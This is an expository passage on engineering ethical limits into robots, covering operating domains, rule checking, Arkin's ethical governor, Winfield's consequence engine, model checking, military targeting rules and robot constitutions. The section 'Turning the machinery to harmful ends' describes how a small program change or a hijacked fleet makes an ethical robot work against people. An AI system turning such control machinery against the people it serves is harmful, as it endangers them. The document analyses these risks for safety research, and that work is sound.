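The two tests of consent contribute surprisingly little to Lin and colleagues' own analysis. They conclude that only the military command consents to the risk from an armed robot, and that the laws of war give neither enemy soldiers nor civilians a right to know what weapons they face. This seems a strange use of the word "consent", because a commander who accepts a risk to villagers is like a smoker whose smoke other people breathe. The other three tests protect civilians, and Lin and colleagues turn them into the standard that a robot should pose no greater danger to civilians than human soldiers do.

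Consent matters more in a hospital. Staff can learn about the linen robot and patients can ask about it, but a visitor or a confused patient may do neither. The risk to them must be low enough to be fair without their consent. The severity of an accident also depends on who is hit. A bump at walking pace might bruise a porter but break an elderly patient's hip.

Lin and colleagues ask what probability of serious harm is acceptable. They do not give a figure, but they consider whether it should be set by each individual, by a reasonable and informed member of the community, or by experts relying on evidence. For military robots they accept only the last option, while conceding that the first-generation problem makes good evidence hard to obtain. They rely on long testing, away from people at first, to provide that evidence.

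Civilian developers also have reason to consult the reasonable member of the community. Engineers can estimate how often a care robot will knock somebody over, but they have no special authority on how much privacy an old man should give up so that the robot can watch him for falls.

### Giving the robot a narrow job

If a risk is too high, narrowing the robot's job may be easier than improving its judgement. Lin and colleagues recommend giving a robot a "virtuous partial character" and making sure that it only enters situations where that character works. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which judges an agent's character rather than its obedience to rules. It also holds that virtues depend on the role, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. A linen robot's partial character would make it give way to people, stay out of bedrooms and call for help when it finds somebody on the floor,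 but would not need to include courage or tact.

The second half of the advice is harder to follow. Somebody has to write down the operating domain, which for this robot might be the corridors and lifts of three floors, at night, on dry ground. The robot then needs a way to detect that it has left the domain, and a safe response. Stopping, the obvious response, can create a new hazard if the robot blocks a fire door during an evacuation.

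Over Iraq, Patriot operated outside the domain that suited it. The Army narrowed the domain of SWORDS after delivery by keeping it behind sandbags in Iraq. That may have been wise, but it left soldiers with something close to a fixed gun.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who want no moral reasoning in the machine, also recommend restricting the context, so a maker can follow this advice without settling the earlier dispute. However, the restriction depends on the owner's cooperation. EPSRC warns that users may make robots do things their designers did not foresee, and a hospital short of porters will be tempted to send the linen robot to a fourth floor. A map that staff cannot edit is a stronger limit than a sentence in the manual. Such limits make the robot less useful, and the maker will face requests to widen the domain, starting with its first customers.

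### Writing rules a machine can check

Inside the domain, the robot needs rules precise enough for a computer to follow. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and Arvind, 2022) presents a method for deriving them from general principles. These are called SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. They specify how the robot should respond when a particular condition arises, rather than setting its overall goals. A separate component can enforce them while the robot runs, as in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026).

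Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. The team first lists what the robot can detect and do. Then ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others choose the principles that apply and find a measurable stand-in for each one. To respect a person's autonomy, for example, the robot checks whether the person agrees to a call. If no combination of abilities and rules is workable, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project, and count that as a success.

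A basic rule has the form "when this happens, do that", often with a time limit. Exceptions begin with "unless", and they can be ambiguous when one follows another. For example, a care robot might be required to call for help after a fall, unless the person refuses, unless the person is unconscious. The last clause could mean that unconsciousness cancels the refusal, so the robot should call. It could also be a second exception to calling, in which case the robot would leave an unconscious person on the floor.

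Common sense picks the first reading, but a computer has none to apply. According to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), earlier formal versions treated "unless" as a kind of "or", which produces logical inconsistencies when there are several exceptions. The remedy is to rewrite the chain as a series of if-then-else steps:

1. If the person is unconscious, call for help.
2. Otherwise, if the person refuses, do not call.
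3. Otherwise, call for help.

The care robot's rules began in a simpler form. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call for emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. A separate rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Both rules look reasonable, and a committee could easily approve them.

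Automated checking found two faults. First, the rules conflict if the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth, so the robot must break one of them. Second, silence counted as refusal under the rule's wording, so the robot was forbidden to call when the user was unconscious and could not assent, which is when a call matters most.

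Calinescu and colleagues fixed the problem by cutting the ban on calling from four minutes to one and applying it only if the user is responsive.

| Situation after a fall | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| User is awake and agrees | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| User is awake and refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| User is unconscious | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
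| User refuses, and the smoke alarm sounds 1 minute after the fall | The rules conflict | Call by the third minute |

To cover unconscious users, the robot must also be able to ask whether the user is all right and recognise a response, so the rule is now only as reliable as the robot's hearing and vision. If the robot counts a groan as a response but not as assent, it will delay the call.

The other repair is less satisfying because, after one minute, the rules no longer prevent the robot from calling against the user's wishes, even if there is no fire. An explicit exception for smoke alarms would remove the conflict and leave the longer ban in place. Someone should also ask whether a refusal from a person with a cognitive impairment, who may just have hit her head, deserves the same weight as anyone else's.

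The search works by translating the rules into formal logic. One program compares rules in pairs to find any two that the robot cannot always obey together, or any rule that makes another redundant. A second program, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), examines the whole set and can also detect rules that block something the robot is meant to do or fail to prevent something it must not do. People have to list the necessary and unacceptable behaviour, so the program cannot detect a danger that nobody wrote down. It also would not flag four minutes as a long time to leave an unconscious person without help, because a rule can be medically poor even if it is consistent with the others.

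After software finds a conflict between rules, people still have to resolve it. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a user asks a care robot to respect their privacy and stop monitoring their vital signs when the robot assesses the medical risk as high. Software can detect this conflict, but choosing between safety and privacy is a value judgement. Lawyers, carers and users can contribute only if they understand the problem, and the raw output is hard for them to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes using a language model to explain the conflicts.

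Even experts can make mistakes when they put formal rules into prose. Calinescu and colleagues write that the repaired fall rule prevents a call unless the user assents or a higher-priority alarm applies. Taken literally, this would again ban the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious. Their formal rule is correct, so a programmer should work from it rather than from the summary.

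### Why the laws of war are harder to code

Lin and colleagues want the laws of war and the rules of engagement to stand in for a complete morality, so that the army does not have to settle which ethical theory is true before it programs a robot. The two most important requirements during combat are that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and never intentionally attack civilians, and that they must use no more force than the military aim justifies. The law still allows an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided their deaths are unintended and the attackers try to minimize them.

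Rules of engagement may therefore include an instruction to minimise collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. A soldier can act on this instruction. It resembles a SLEEC rule but gives a robot no threshold for acceptable harm. Taken alone, it would forbid all firing, since not firing causes the least damage. To permit any attack, it would also have to specify how much harm to civilians is acceptable for a given military gain, which it does not do.

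Lin and colleagues ask whether the robot should hold back only if it expects more civilian than combatant deaths, or as soon as it expects at least half as many. The first rule would allow an attack that would probably kill four combatants and three civilians, but the second would forbid it. They also ask whether killing one high-ranking combatant could justify five civilian deaths, or ten million dollars of unnecessary damage.

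Even an exact ratio doesn't settle how the robot should handle uncertainty. Suppose an attack would kill five combatants, and the robot's sensors indicate a 90% chance that the building beside them is empty and a 10% chance that 20 civilians are sheltering in it, all of whom would die. The expected number of civilian deaths is two, which is less than half of five, so even a robot using the stricter ratio could fire. But many commanders would refuse to take a one-in-ten chance of killing 20 people. Somebody would have to program that refusal by adding a limit on the worst case, and justify the number chosen.

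Human soldiers work with the same vague rule, and they also get it wrong. But a commander can judge each case as it arises and explain the decision afterwards, while a programmer has to choose the numbers in advance. A written choice is also harder to disown, which may be one reason armies leave the rule vague.

A developer can replace a legal rule with a cruder one that a computer can check. For example, the robot must not fire if it detects anyone within 50 metres of the target whom it has not identified as a combatant. This would prevent some lawful attacks, and it still depends on the robot telling combatants from civilians. Some experts whom Lin and colleagues cite think that is too difficult for a machine, particularly when insurgents dress as civilians.

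The problem is smaller when the robot has a narrower job. Lin and colleagues discuss the Navy's Phalanx, a gun that can fire on incoming missiles without human approval, and suggest that the benefits outweigh the risks more clearly for a last line of defence. A ship on the open sea has few civilians near its line of fire. Patriot was also defensive, but it shared its airspace with thousands of friendly flights.

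## Checking each action against written rules

Once people have written the limits down, the robot needs a component that applies them while it works. Engineers have developed two main designs. An ethical governor checks each action the robot is about to take against a list of rules, and blocks or changes any action that breaks one. A consequence engine simulates each action open to the robot and compares how the people nearby would fare. Developers can add either one without rewriting the software that plans the robot's movements.

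### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, described the ethical governor in 2009, in work funded by the US Army. The ethical governor sits between the software that plans a robot's actions and the motors and weapons that carry them out, and it checks only actions that could kill. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds.

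The governor first gathers evidence from the sensor readings, the proposed action and details of the mission, such as a map of where the robot may fire. It turns this evidence into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital. It repeats the process for every proposed action so that it doesn't carry over outdated statements.

The design also requires the robot's perception system to attach a degree of certainty to each label, such as "combatant". Before the mission, somebody sets a threshold for each kind of object. If the certainty is below the threshold, the robot may move to get a better view, but it may not fire.

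The governor stores each rule as a record with several fields:

| Field | What it holds | Example from the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The law or order behind the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Short description | A label for the operator | Closeness to cultural property |
| Full description | The legal rule in prose | No attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
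| Logical form | The condition that the computer tests | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

Another field sorts the rules into classes, such as proportionality, so that the program can check them in order. The computer tests only the logical form of each rule. The descriptions are for people, so that when the governor blocks an action, it can show the operator which rule was responsible. It also notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. The laws of war are kept in permanent storage, and changing them requires two keys. Orders for a single mission are kept in temporary storage. An operator can also override a rule, so the governor places weaker limits on the people in charge than on the robot.

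The program applies its tests in a fixed order:

1. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it does not fire.
2. If any prohibition applies, it does not fire, and it reports the reason.
3. If no obligation to fire applies, it does not fire.
4. If no available weapon and firing position would keep the harm to civilians within the set limit, it does not fire.

The robot therefore withholds fire by default, and attacks only if no rule forbids it and an order requires it. Forgetting to program an obligation is safer than forgetting a prohibition, because a missing obligation makes the robot fire less often than its commanders want, while a missing prohibition may let it fire at something it should have spared.

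The last test requires a kind of number that armies leave out of their rules of engagement. Arkin and his colleagues supplied a table of values, which they stressed were hypothetical, for five levels of military importance. The robot may cause no collateral damage at the lowest level, a little at the second, and a lot at the highest. The table rules out nothing at the highest level, so only the prohibitions still protect civilians there.

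In a demonstration, the governor checked the actions of a simulated drone whose planning software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and the drone flew on. In another, the drone was under orders to attack convoys, and it found one between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a point from which a bomb would destroy the convoy without damaging either building. The bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi, which the governor's limits allowed.

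The weapon search protects civilians less than it may seem to. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the first cannot meet the limits. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a missile had a 20% chance and could harm them up to 20 feet away. Because the bomb met the limit, the program did not check whether a missile would have spared the taxi. It minimises the harm from the chosen weapon, but not the harm overall. A commander might prefer this, but it would surprise someone who had heard only that the governor minimises civilian casualties.

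The governor cannot itself tell a soldier from a farmer. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that other engineers would eventually provide accurate recognition. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the case studies gave the governor the relevant facts in advance. The demonstrations therefore show that the program applies its rules correctly when its information is correct.

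### A governor in a hospital

The same structure would work for the robot that carries linen. Suppose it may enter a stretch of corridor only if it estimates at least a 95% chance that the way is clear, and must otherwise stop. The rule is easy to state and check, and most people would call it cautious.

Suppose the robot's detector misses one person in 1,000 and reports with high certainty that the corridor is empty. A robot that meets 50 people a day will miss one about every 20 days, and a company with 200 such robots should expect ten misses a day. Most of these people will step aside, but a patient asleep in a wheelchair or lying on the floor will not. When the robot hits such a patient, the governor has correctly applied a sound rule to a false report that the way was clear.

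Raising the threshold to 99% would help only when the detector is unsure, not when it is confidently wrong. It would also make the robot stop more often, and the staff might lose patience and switch the check off. A second sensor would help more. If it missed one person in 100, and its misses were unrelated to those of the first, the two together would miss one in 100,000, and the fleet would miss somebody every ten days instead of ten times a day. But the misses may well be related, since a person under a dark blanket on the floor is hard for many sensors to detect. Low speed and a soft bumper reduce the harm even after every detector has failed. The miss rate in this example is invented, and a real developer would have to measure it through statistical testing.

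Withholding an action also suits a drone better than a hospital robot. A drone rarely harms a bystander by holding its fire, but the linen robot has to raise the alarm when a patient collapses. Its governor therefore needs obligations to act as well as prohibitions.

Arkin later worked on a governor of this kind for people with Parkinson's disease. The illness often affects the facial muscles, so a caregiver can misread a patient's feelings. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the system monitors patient and caregiver for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture. Like the earlier governor, it gathers evidence and applies rules in separate steps. It also has more time to compute than a robot trying to prevent a collision.

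### Simulating each action first

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that could step in to prevent physical harm. Twice a second, its consequence engine simulates each of the robot's possible next actions and scores the result for everyone involved. It then passes its preferences to the robot's ordinary controller. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the simulator has three parts: a model of the robot's current surroundings, a model of the robot itself and an exact copy of its control software. Because of the copy, the simulated robot should respond to an obstacle as the real one would.

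Winfield and colleagues explain the idea with a robot and a woman who are both heading for a hole in the ground. They score danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) and give a slow collision a 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The woman falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the woman and stops her |
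| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The woman falls into the hole |

If all the robot's actions are equally safe for the human, its rule is to pick one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. Here it turns right and bumps into her. A rule that only forbade collisions would have blocked the one action that could save her, and standing still, the usual safe default, would have let her fall.

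The rule counts actions as "equally safe" even when they all leave a person in equal danger, so if the woman will fall whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. This is sensible if the robot really can't help her, but the engine compares only the four actions on its list, so it could never choose to shout a warning. The rule also gives people absolute priority. The robot would drive into the hole to save someone from a light bump, which few owners of an expensive machine would accept.

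Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck, which could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, stood in for the human. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the team had programmed the arena's layout in advance. The main robot used its own sensors only to avoid nearby obstacles.

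The simulator ran on a laptop, about 600 times faster than real time. In the half second allowed for each round, it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to project about 30 actions ten seconds ahead.

On its own, the robot steered around the hole every time. When the second e-puck headed for the hole, the robot left its route and drove towards the e-puck, which turned away to avoid a collision and so missed the hole. This worked in every run, and the robot then continued to its goal.

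The team then added a third e-puck, so that two proxy humans headed for the hole at the same time. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports that the robot saved one proxy in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had enough time to save one, but it sometimes started towards one proxy, turned towards the other and reached neither, which Winfield called dithering. He later conceded that saying the robot changed its mind was a little too anthropomorphic, although it did change its decision.

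The engine started over every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. This helped when one person was in danger, because each new round corrected errors in the predicted path, but when two were in danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the choice. The successes were partly due to luck. Because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, the engine sometimes detected one danger and acted on it before the other appeared.

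Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule to break the tie, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. This was reasonable in an experiment, but a manufacturer could not leave the tie unresolved. If the robot had chosen at random and kept to its choice, it would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failed runs. Ethicists may need to decide whether a child comes before an adult, but it takes no ethical theory to see that helping either person is better than turning back and forth between them. One reader of the blog quoted a novel by Asimov in which robots settle an exact tie at random and keep to the result.

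The proxies were also easier to save than people would be. They moved in nearly straight lines and turned away whenever something came close, whereas a person might stop, stumble or get hurt in the collision. A simulator that predicts movement can assess only some kinds of harm. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation would not reveal a risk to somebody's free will, and that it would probably be hard to simulate how private information might spread among family members and health workers.

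A later version, on humanoid robots, simulated only a limited set of options, which the underlying control software proposed. That software had therefore already made part of the ethical choice before the engine began.

### What model checking can prove

Thirty-three runs can reveal a fault but cannot rule out others. Model checking uses a computer to search every state of a model of the system and prove that a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied it to a consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015).

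They could not check the original experiment directly, because a robot in a real arena can be in infinitely many positions and the search needs a finite number. They rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

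The original robot chose actions by a weighted score, but the rewritten engine uses a series of filters. It has a priority list, in this case humans and then the robot, and a number for the severity of each outcome. It keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, then narrows those to the ones best for the robot. Other software then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal. In the example of the woman and the hole, the first filter would leave only the move to the right, because 4 is less than 10.

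Dennis and colleagues used the search to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because in some states the hole lay between the robot and a human. They then proved, for both humans, that the human does not fall if the robot has detected that the human is in danger and has a safe path to them.

In the same model, though, the second human fell into the hole about 72% of the time, while the first never fell. The proof and this figure are both correct, because the proven property applies only when the robot has a safe path. The robot first moved to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless move would leave the robot unable to help later.

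The 72% figure is not an estimate for a real robot, because the grid was much cruder than the arena and the humans moved differently. But it does show that developers have to read a proof carefully. A manager who heard only that "the robot always saves a person it can reach" might approve a machine that regularly moves to where it can't reach the person in danger.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. The computer checked all 65,536 cases. The engine chose an action that it predicted would drop the human into the hole only when every other action would have done so too. They proved similar results for the other outcomes, which showed that the engine applied the intended priorities. The whole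 prototype took less than a week to build, so a tight deadline is a poor reason not to attempt a proof, at least for a system this small.

The proof takes the engine's predictions as given. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop, the engine can rank the actions correctly and still choose a harmful one. The proof also takes the priorities as given, and people outside the system have to choose them. The language in which Dennis and colleagues wrote the engine cannot express exceptions, such as allowing the robot to move uncomfortably close to someone to avoid its own destruction. It also cannot make the severity of an outcome depend on the context. They expect the language to be too simple for many household robots, which have to balance a person's privacy against the need to report a problem.

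Such a proof could rule out a programming error that sends the linen robot towards a detected person when a clear path is available. It would not reduce the ten misses a day, because the simulation doesn't include people the detector misses.

Other researchers have used formal proofs in a similar way. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system that ranks emergency plans for unmanned aircraft by the ethical principles they would break. Model checking showed that ETHAN chose a plan that broke a principle only if the alternatives were worse. *Formal Raising* (2026) reviews later work that represents actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden and analyses them by model checking. It also covers a project in which Priya and Rao applied automated theorem proving to properties such as fairness in loan-prediction software. As with the care robot's rules, someone must first translate the principle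 into formal terms, and the proof is only as useful as that translation.

### Turning the machinery to harmful ends

A proof also applies only to the program that the computer checked, so it doesn't cover later changes. For *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) built a humanoid robot that predicted what its partner in a simple game was about to do, and stepped in when the partner was about to make a mistake. After a very small change to the program, the same robot competed with its partner or worked against it. To help someone, a robot needs to predict what they will do and what would be good or bad for them, and it could use the same predictions to harm them.

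Vanderelst and Winfield worry that a dishonest manufacturer might exploit customers, an owner or technician might choose bad settings, or a criminal might break into a whole fleet. They recommend that robots have no user-adjustable ethical settings, and they discuss encryption and remote checks on the rules. They do not think these measures would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the danger raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

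Their experiment shows that the change is easy for someone with full access to the program, but it does not measure how likely an attacker is to get that access. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls a driverless car can do great harm whether or not the car has an ethical component, but they think explicit ethical rules make the attacker's job easier.

The risk also seems greater for a consequence engine than for a governor, because a corrupted engine can select harmful actions. A governor can only block actions, so a corrupted one may fail to stop a harmful action or may halt the robot, but it cannot initiate an attack. This is a reason to prefer a simple veto wherever stopping is safe. Arkin's requirement of two keys to change the permanent rules addresses part of the problem, but it would not help if both keyholders agreed to misuse the robot.

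### The objection from faulty perception

Rules that nobody has tampered with may still be useless if the robot cannot recognise what they refer to. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, has raised this objection to armed robots for years. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) considers the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot". A computer can follow it only if somebody defines a civilian in terms it can test, but the laws of war define a civilian mainly as a person who is not a combatant. They also require soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Programmers could implement this by setting a threshold of certainty, but the law does not specify what the threshold should be.

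Second, Sharkey argues that a robot's sensors might detect that something is human, but not much more. In wars against insurgents, telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on understanding people's intentions. His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

The burial example is awkward for Arkin's demonstration because the governor's decision, which most people would approve of, had nothing to do with the funeral. The simulated drone spared the soldiers because they were in a cemetery, and cemeteries were on its list of protected places. If they had been burying a comrade in an open field, that prohibition would not have applied.

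In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) criticises the governor as a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems, which nobody has yet developed. He also separates two problems of proportionality. The easy one is choosing a weapon that causes less damage, and the military already had software for that. The hard one is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack might achieve and whom it might kill. He thinks accountable human commanders should make that decision. The prototype addresses the hard problem with a table of military importance, but its designers made up the numbers for a demonstration.

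Some of Sharkey's case is out of date. His 2009 claim that face recognition did not work on moving people in real time no longer holds. He also overstates his case when he writes that the governor has no inference engine, since the 2009 prototype included a simple program that drew conclusions from its rules. But even with better cameras, a system would still need a definition of a civilian, and even if it recognised rifles perfectly, it would still have to determine why a child was holding one.

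In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin responds to those who want a ban. He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. Future sensors may detect more than human eyes can, and a robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person. It also feels no anger or fear. Like Lin and colleagues, Arkin holds that robots should break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. He thinks they could meet this standard in narrow situations, though "not soon and not easily".

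The point about self-preservation is a good one. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado fired because they believed a missile was coming at them. An unmanned battery could have waited, at least if it had only itself to defend. But holding fire when unsure helps only if the robot is unsure when it is wrong. A drone that confidently mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters will pass the threshold, just as the linen robot does when it misses a patient.

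Arkin concedes much of what Sharkey says about the present state of the technology. He describes his own work as "baby-steps", tested in simulation, and lists target recognition among the hard problems still to solve. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and he warns against rushing to develop and deploy it. Sharkey wants a ban, partly because he suspects that human-level recognition may be beyond computation, while Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier. Their disagreement about whether to build these weapons therefore depends a good deal on whether they expect machines to reach that level, though Sharkey would also object that nobody can hold a robot to account.

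### Governors built in 2026

Researchers have continued to build governors for civilian robots, and the part that applies the rules now works well. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes one for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. The governor has nine rules, which four academic experts helped to refine. It selected the required response in all 750 test cases, which had randomly chosen conditions, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel about eight centimetres in that time. The designers can also replace the rules while the robot is running.

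In these tests, a program supplied the situation to the governor, so the perfect score shows that the governor followed its rules, not that it could recognise a patient in pain. The team also gave a small demonstration on a real robot.

The rules can be doubtful. One tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them, and if it has already done so, it asks how they are. It checks only afterward for a physical problem that would require suspending the session and calling a nurse. The designers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they think the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. But a patient with moderate pain would first get encouragement, and the governor would receive a perfect score for giving it.

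Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, use a filter that looks for a new action close to the original but breaking the rules less, rather than simply allowing or blocking the original. A formula balances the two aims. They tested the filter on four simulated agents crossing a shared space. Without it, the agents came too close to one another in 18.7% of time steps. Rules about each agent's own behaviour reduced this only to 17.9%, while the full version, with rules about pairs and the whole group, reduced it to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4% to 91.5%.

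This is useful evidence that a fleet may need rules that no single robot's governor contains. But the formula only penalizes breaking a rule, so a strong enough reason to keep the original action can outweigh the penalty. Arkin's prohibitions never allow this. Batzorig and colleagues assume that somebody has already specified the rules, and they have not tried the filter on physical robots.

They call the running total of violations "mechanical guilt". Sharkey had complained about Arkin's work naming program parts after what researchers hope they will do. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. The total may help an inspector, but it is not guilt, and the name could lead a buyer to expect more than the filter provides.

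The governor designed specifically for a robot arm has the weakest results. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) use a small language model to read a written description of the arm's task and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. They then calculate a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × probability of being unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

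If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The uncertainty is one minus the probability of the more likely answer, so it is highest when safe and unsafe are equally likely. The variance measures how far apart the two probabilities are, so it rises as the uncertainty falls. These last two terms partly cancel out, and the score mostly follows the first. As a result, high uncertainty hardly makes the governor more likely to stop, as it should in a cautious design.

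The model learned from short texts about acceptable and unacceptable everyday behaviour. It correctly classified about 73% of the examples held back from training. It caught 866 unsafe cases, missed 419 and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. Because it missed about a third of the unsafe cases, it is not the conservative safety filter that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe. They also report that during training its errors grew on new examples but shrank on the ones it was learning from, a sign that it was partly memorising them.

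In tests on descriptions of tasks for a simulated arm, the governor gave higher scores to the more dangerous tasks. The tests do not show that it prevents injuries, because it scores only the text and has no camera or proximity sensor. If somebody put a hand under the gripper after the task had begun, the description would not change. The plan is to add vision and proximity sensing and to test the governor on real robots.

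## Setting limits for robots run by learned models

The ethical governor can check an action because the planning software first specifies its target, weapon and position. Many newer robots have no such planner. They run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The model outputs a stream of numbers that don't identify the objects involved, so a governor can't check them directly against a rule such as "never pour bleach into a drinking cup."

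### From camera image to movement

Nearly all of these models have the same three parts (Li, Yin and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). An image encoder converts the camera picture into numbers that represent its contents. A language model combines those numbers with the instruction and, in some systems, the positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into commands for the robot.

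A command to a robot arm may be just seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle, and one for whether it is open or closed. The model often predicts several commands from a single image. This makes the movement smoother, but the arm spends part of its time acting on old information. In simulations for *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the arm 20 commands a second, and the slower of their two models took in new images only once every eight commands, or every 0.4 seconds.

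Engineers first train the image and language parts on pictures and text from the internet. Then they collect demonstrations, often by having people steer a robot remotely, and train the model to copy them. At every step the model assigns a probability to the movement that the demonstrator made, and training reduces a penalty:

penalty = −(sum over all steps of the log probability of the demonstrated movement)

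Training a model to imitate people penalizes it less the more closely it copies the demonstrator, and no term in the penalty measures harm. A model trained on a thousand recordings of people pouring water learns to pour. The recordings probably don't include anyone picking up a bottle of bleach, reading the label and putting it down, so the model may not learn when not to pour.

A checker can still use the seven numbers to block a command that would swing the arm too fast or take it outside its workspace. But the numbers may be the same whether the gripper holds water or bleach. The network may represent the difference internally, but not as a statement that a rule could test.

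Some robots have a reasoning model that breaks an instruction into steps in ordinary language, such as "pick up the white bottle", and passes them to the action model. A checker can read these steps, but they will help it spot a danger only if the reasoning model has recognised what is in the bottle.

### Generating a robot constitution

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things mean. Pouring bleach into a cup takes the same motion as pouring it into a bucket, but it is dangerous because someone might drink from the cup. There are too many such cases to list, and nobody can stage real accidents to collect them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind had AI models invent the cases and write rules to prevent them.

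The result is a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers give a model to follow when it directs a robot. Using one is simple, because the engineer only has to put the text in front of each request. Producing the rules takes four steps:

1. Take an ordinary photograph of a home or office from a camera on a robot or a person's head.
2. Ask a vision-language model, which reads images and text and writes text, how to make the scene risky. It might suggest adding a small child or a chainsaw.
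3. Have an image generator make that change.
4. Ask the vision-language model to imagine several jobs the robot might be doing there, with good, neutral and harmful instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the harmful ones.

The chainsaw picture led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The picture also shows why the robot's job matters, since cutting the leg off a table is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing away dinner.

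This process yields thousands of narrow rules, many of them near-duplicates. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, a companion study that draws its cases from science fiction, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) describe how they merge such rules. A language model considers the rules one at a time and rejects any with an ethical problem. If a new rule overlaps with one already on the list, the model keeps the more important one. To assemble one list of 128 rules, it rejected 1,446 for overlap and 579 for ethical problems, and accepted about 6%. The model compares rules only in pairs, so it can miss a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined.

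The surviving rules still have unwritten exceptions, so a second procedure amends the rules automatically. A language model invents a situation in which obeying a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For example, a robot that took Asimov's first law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

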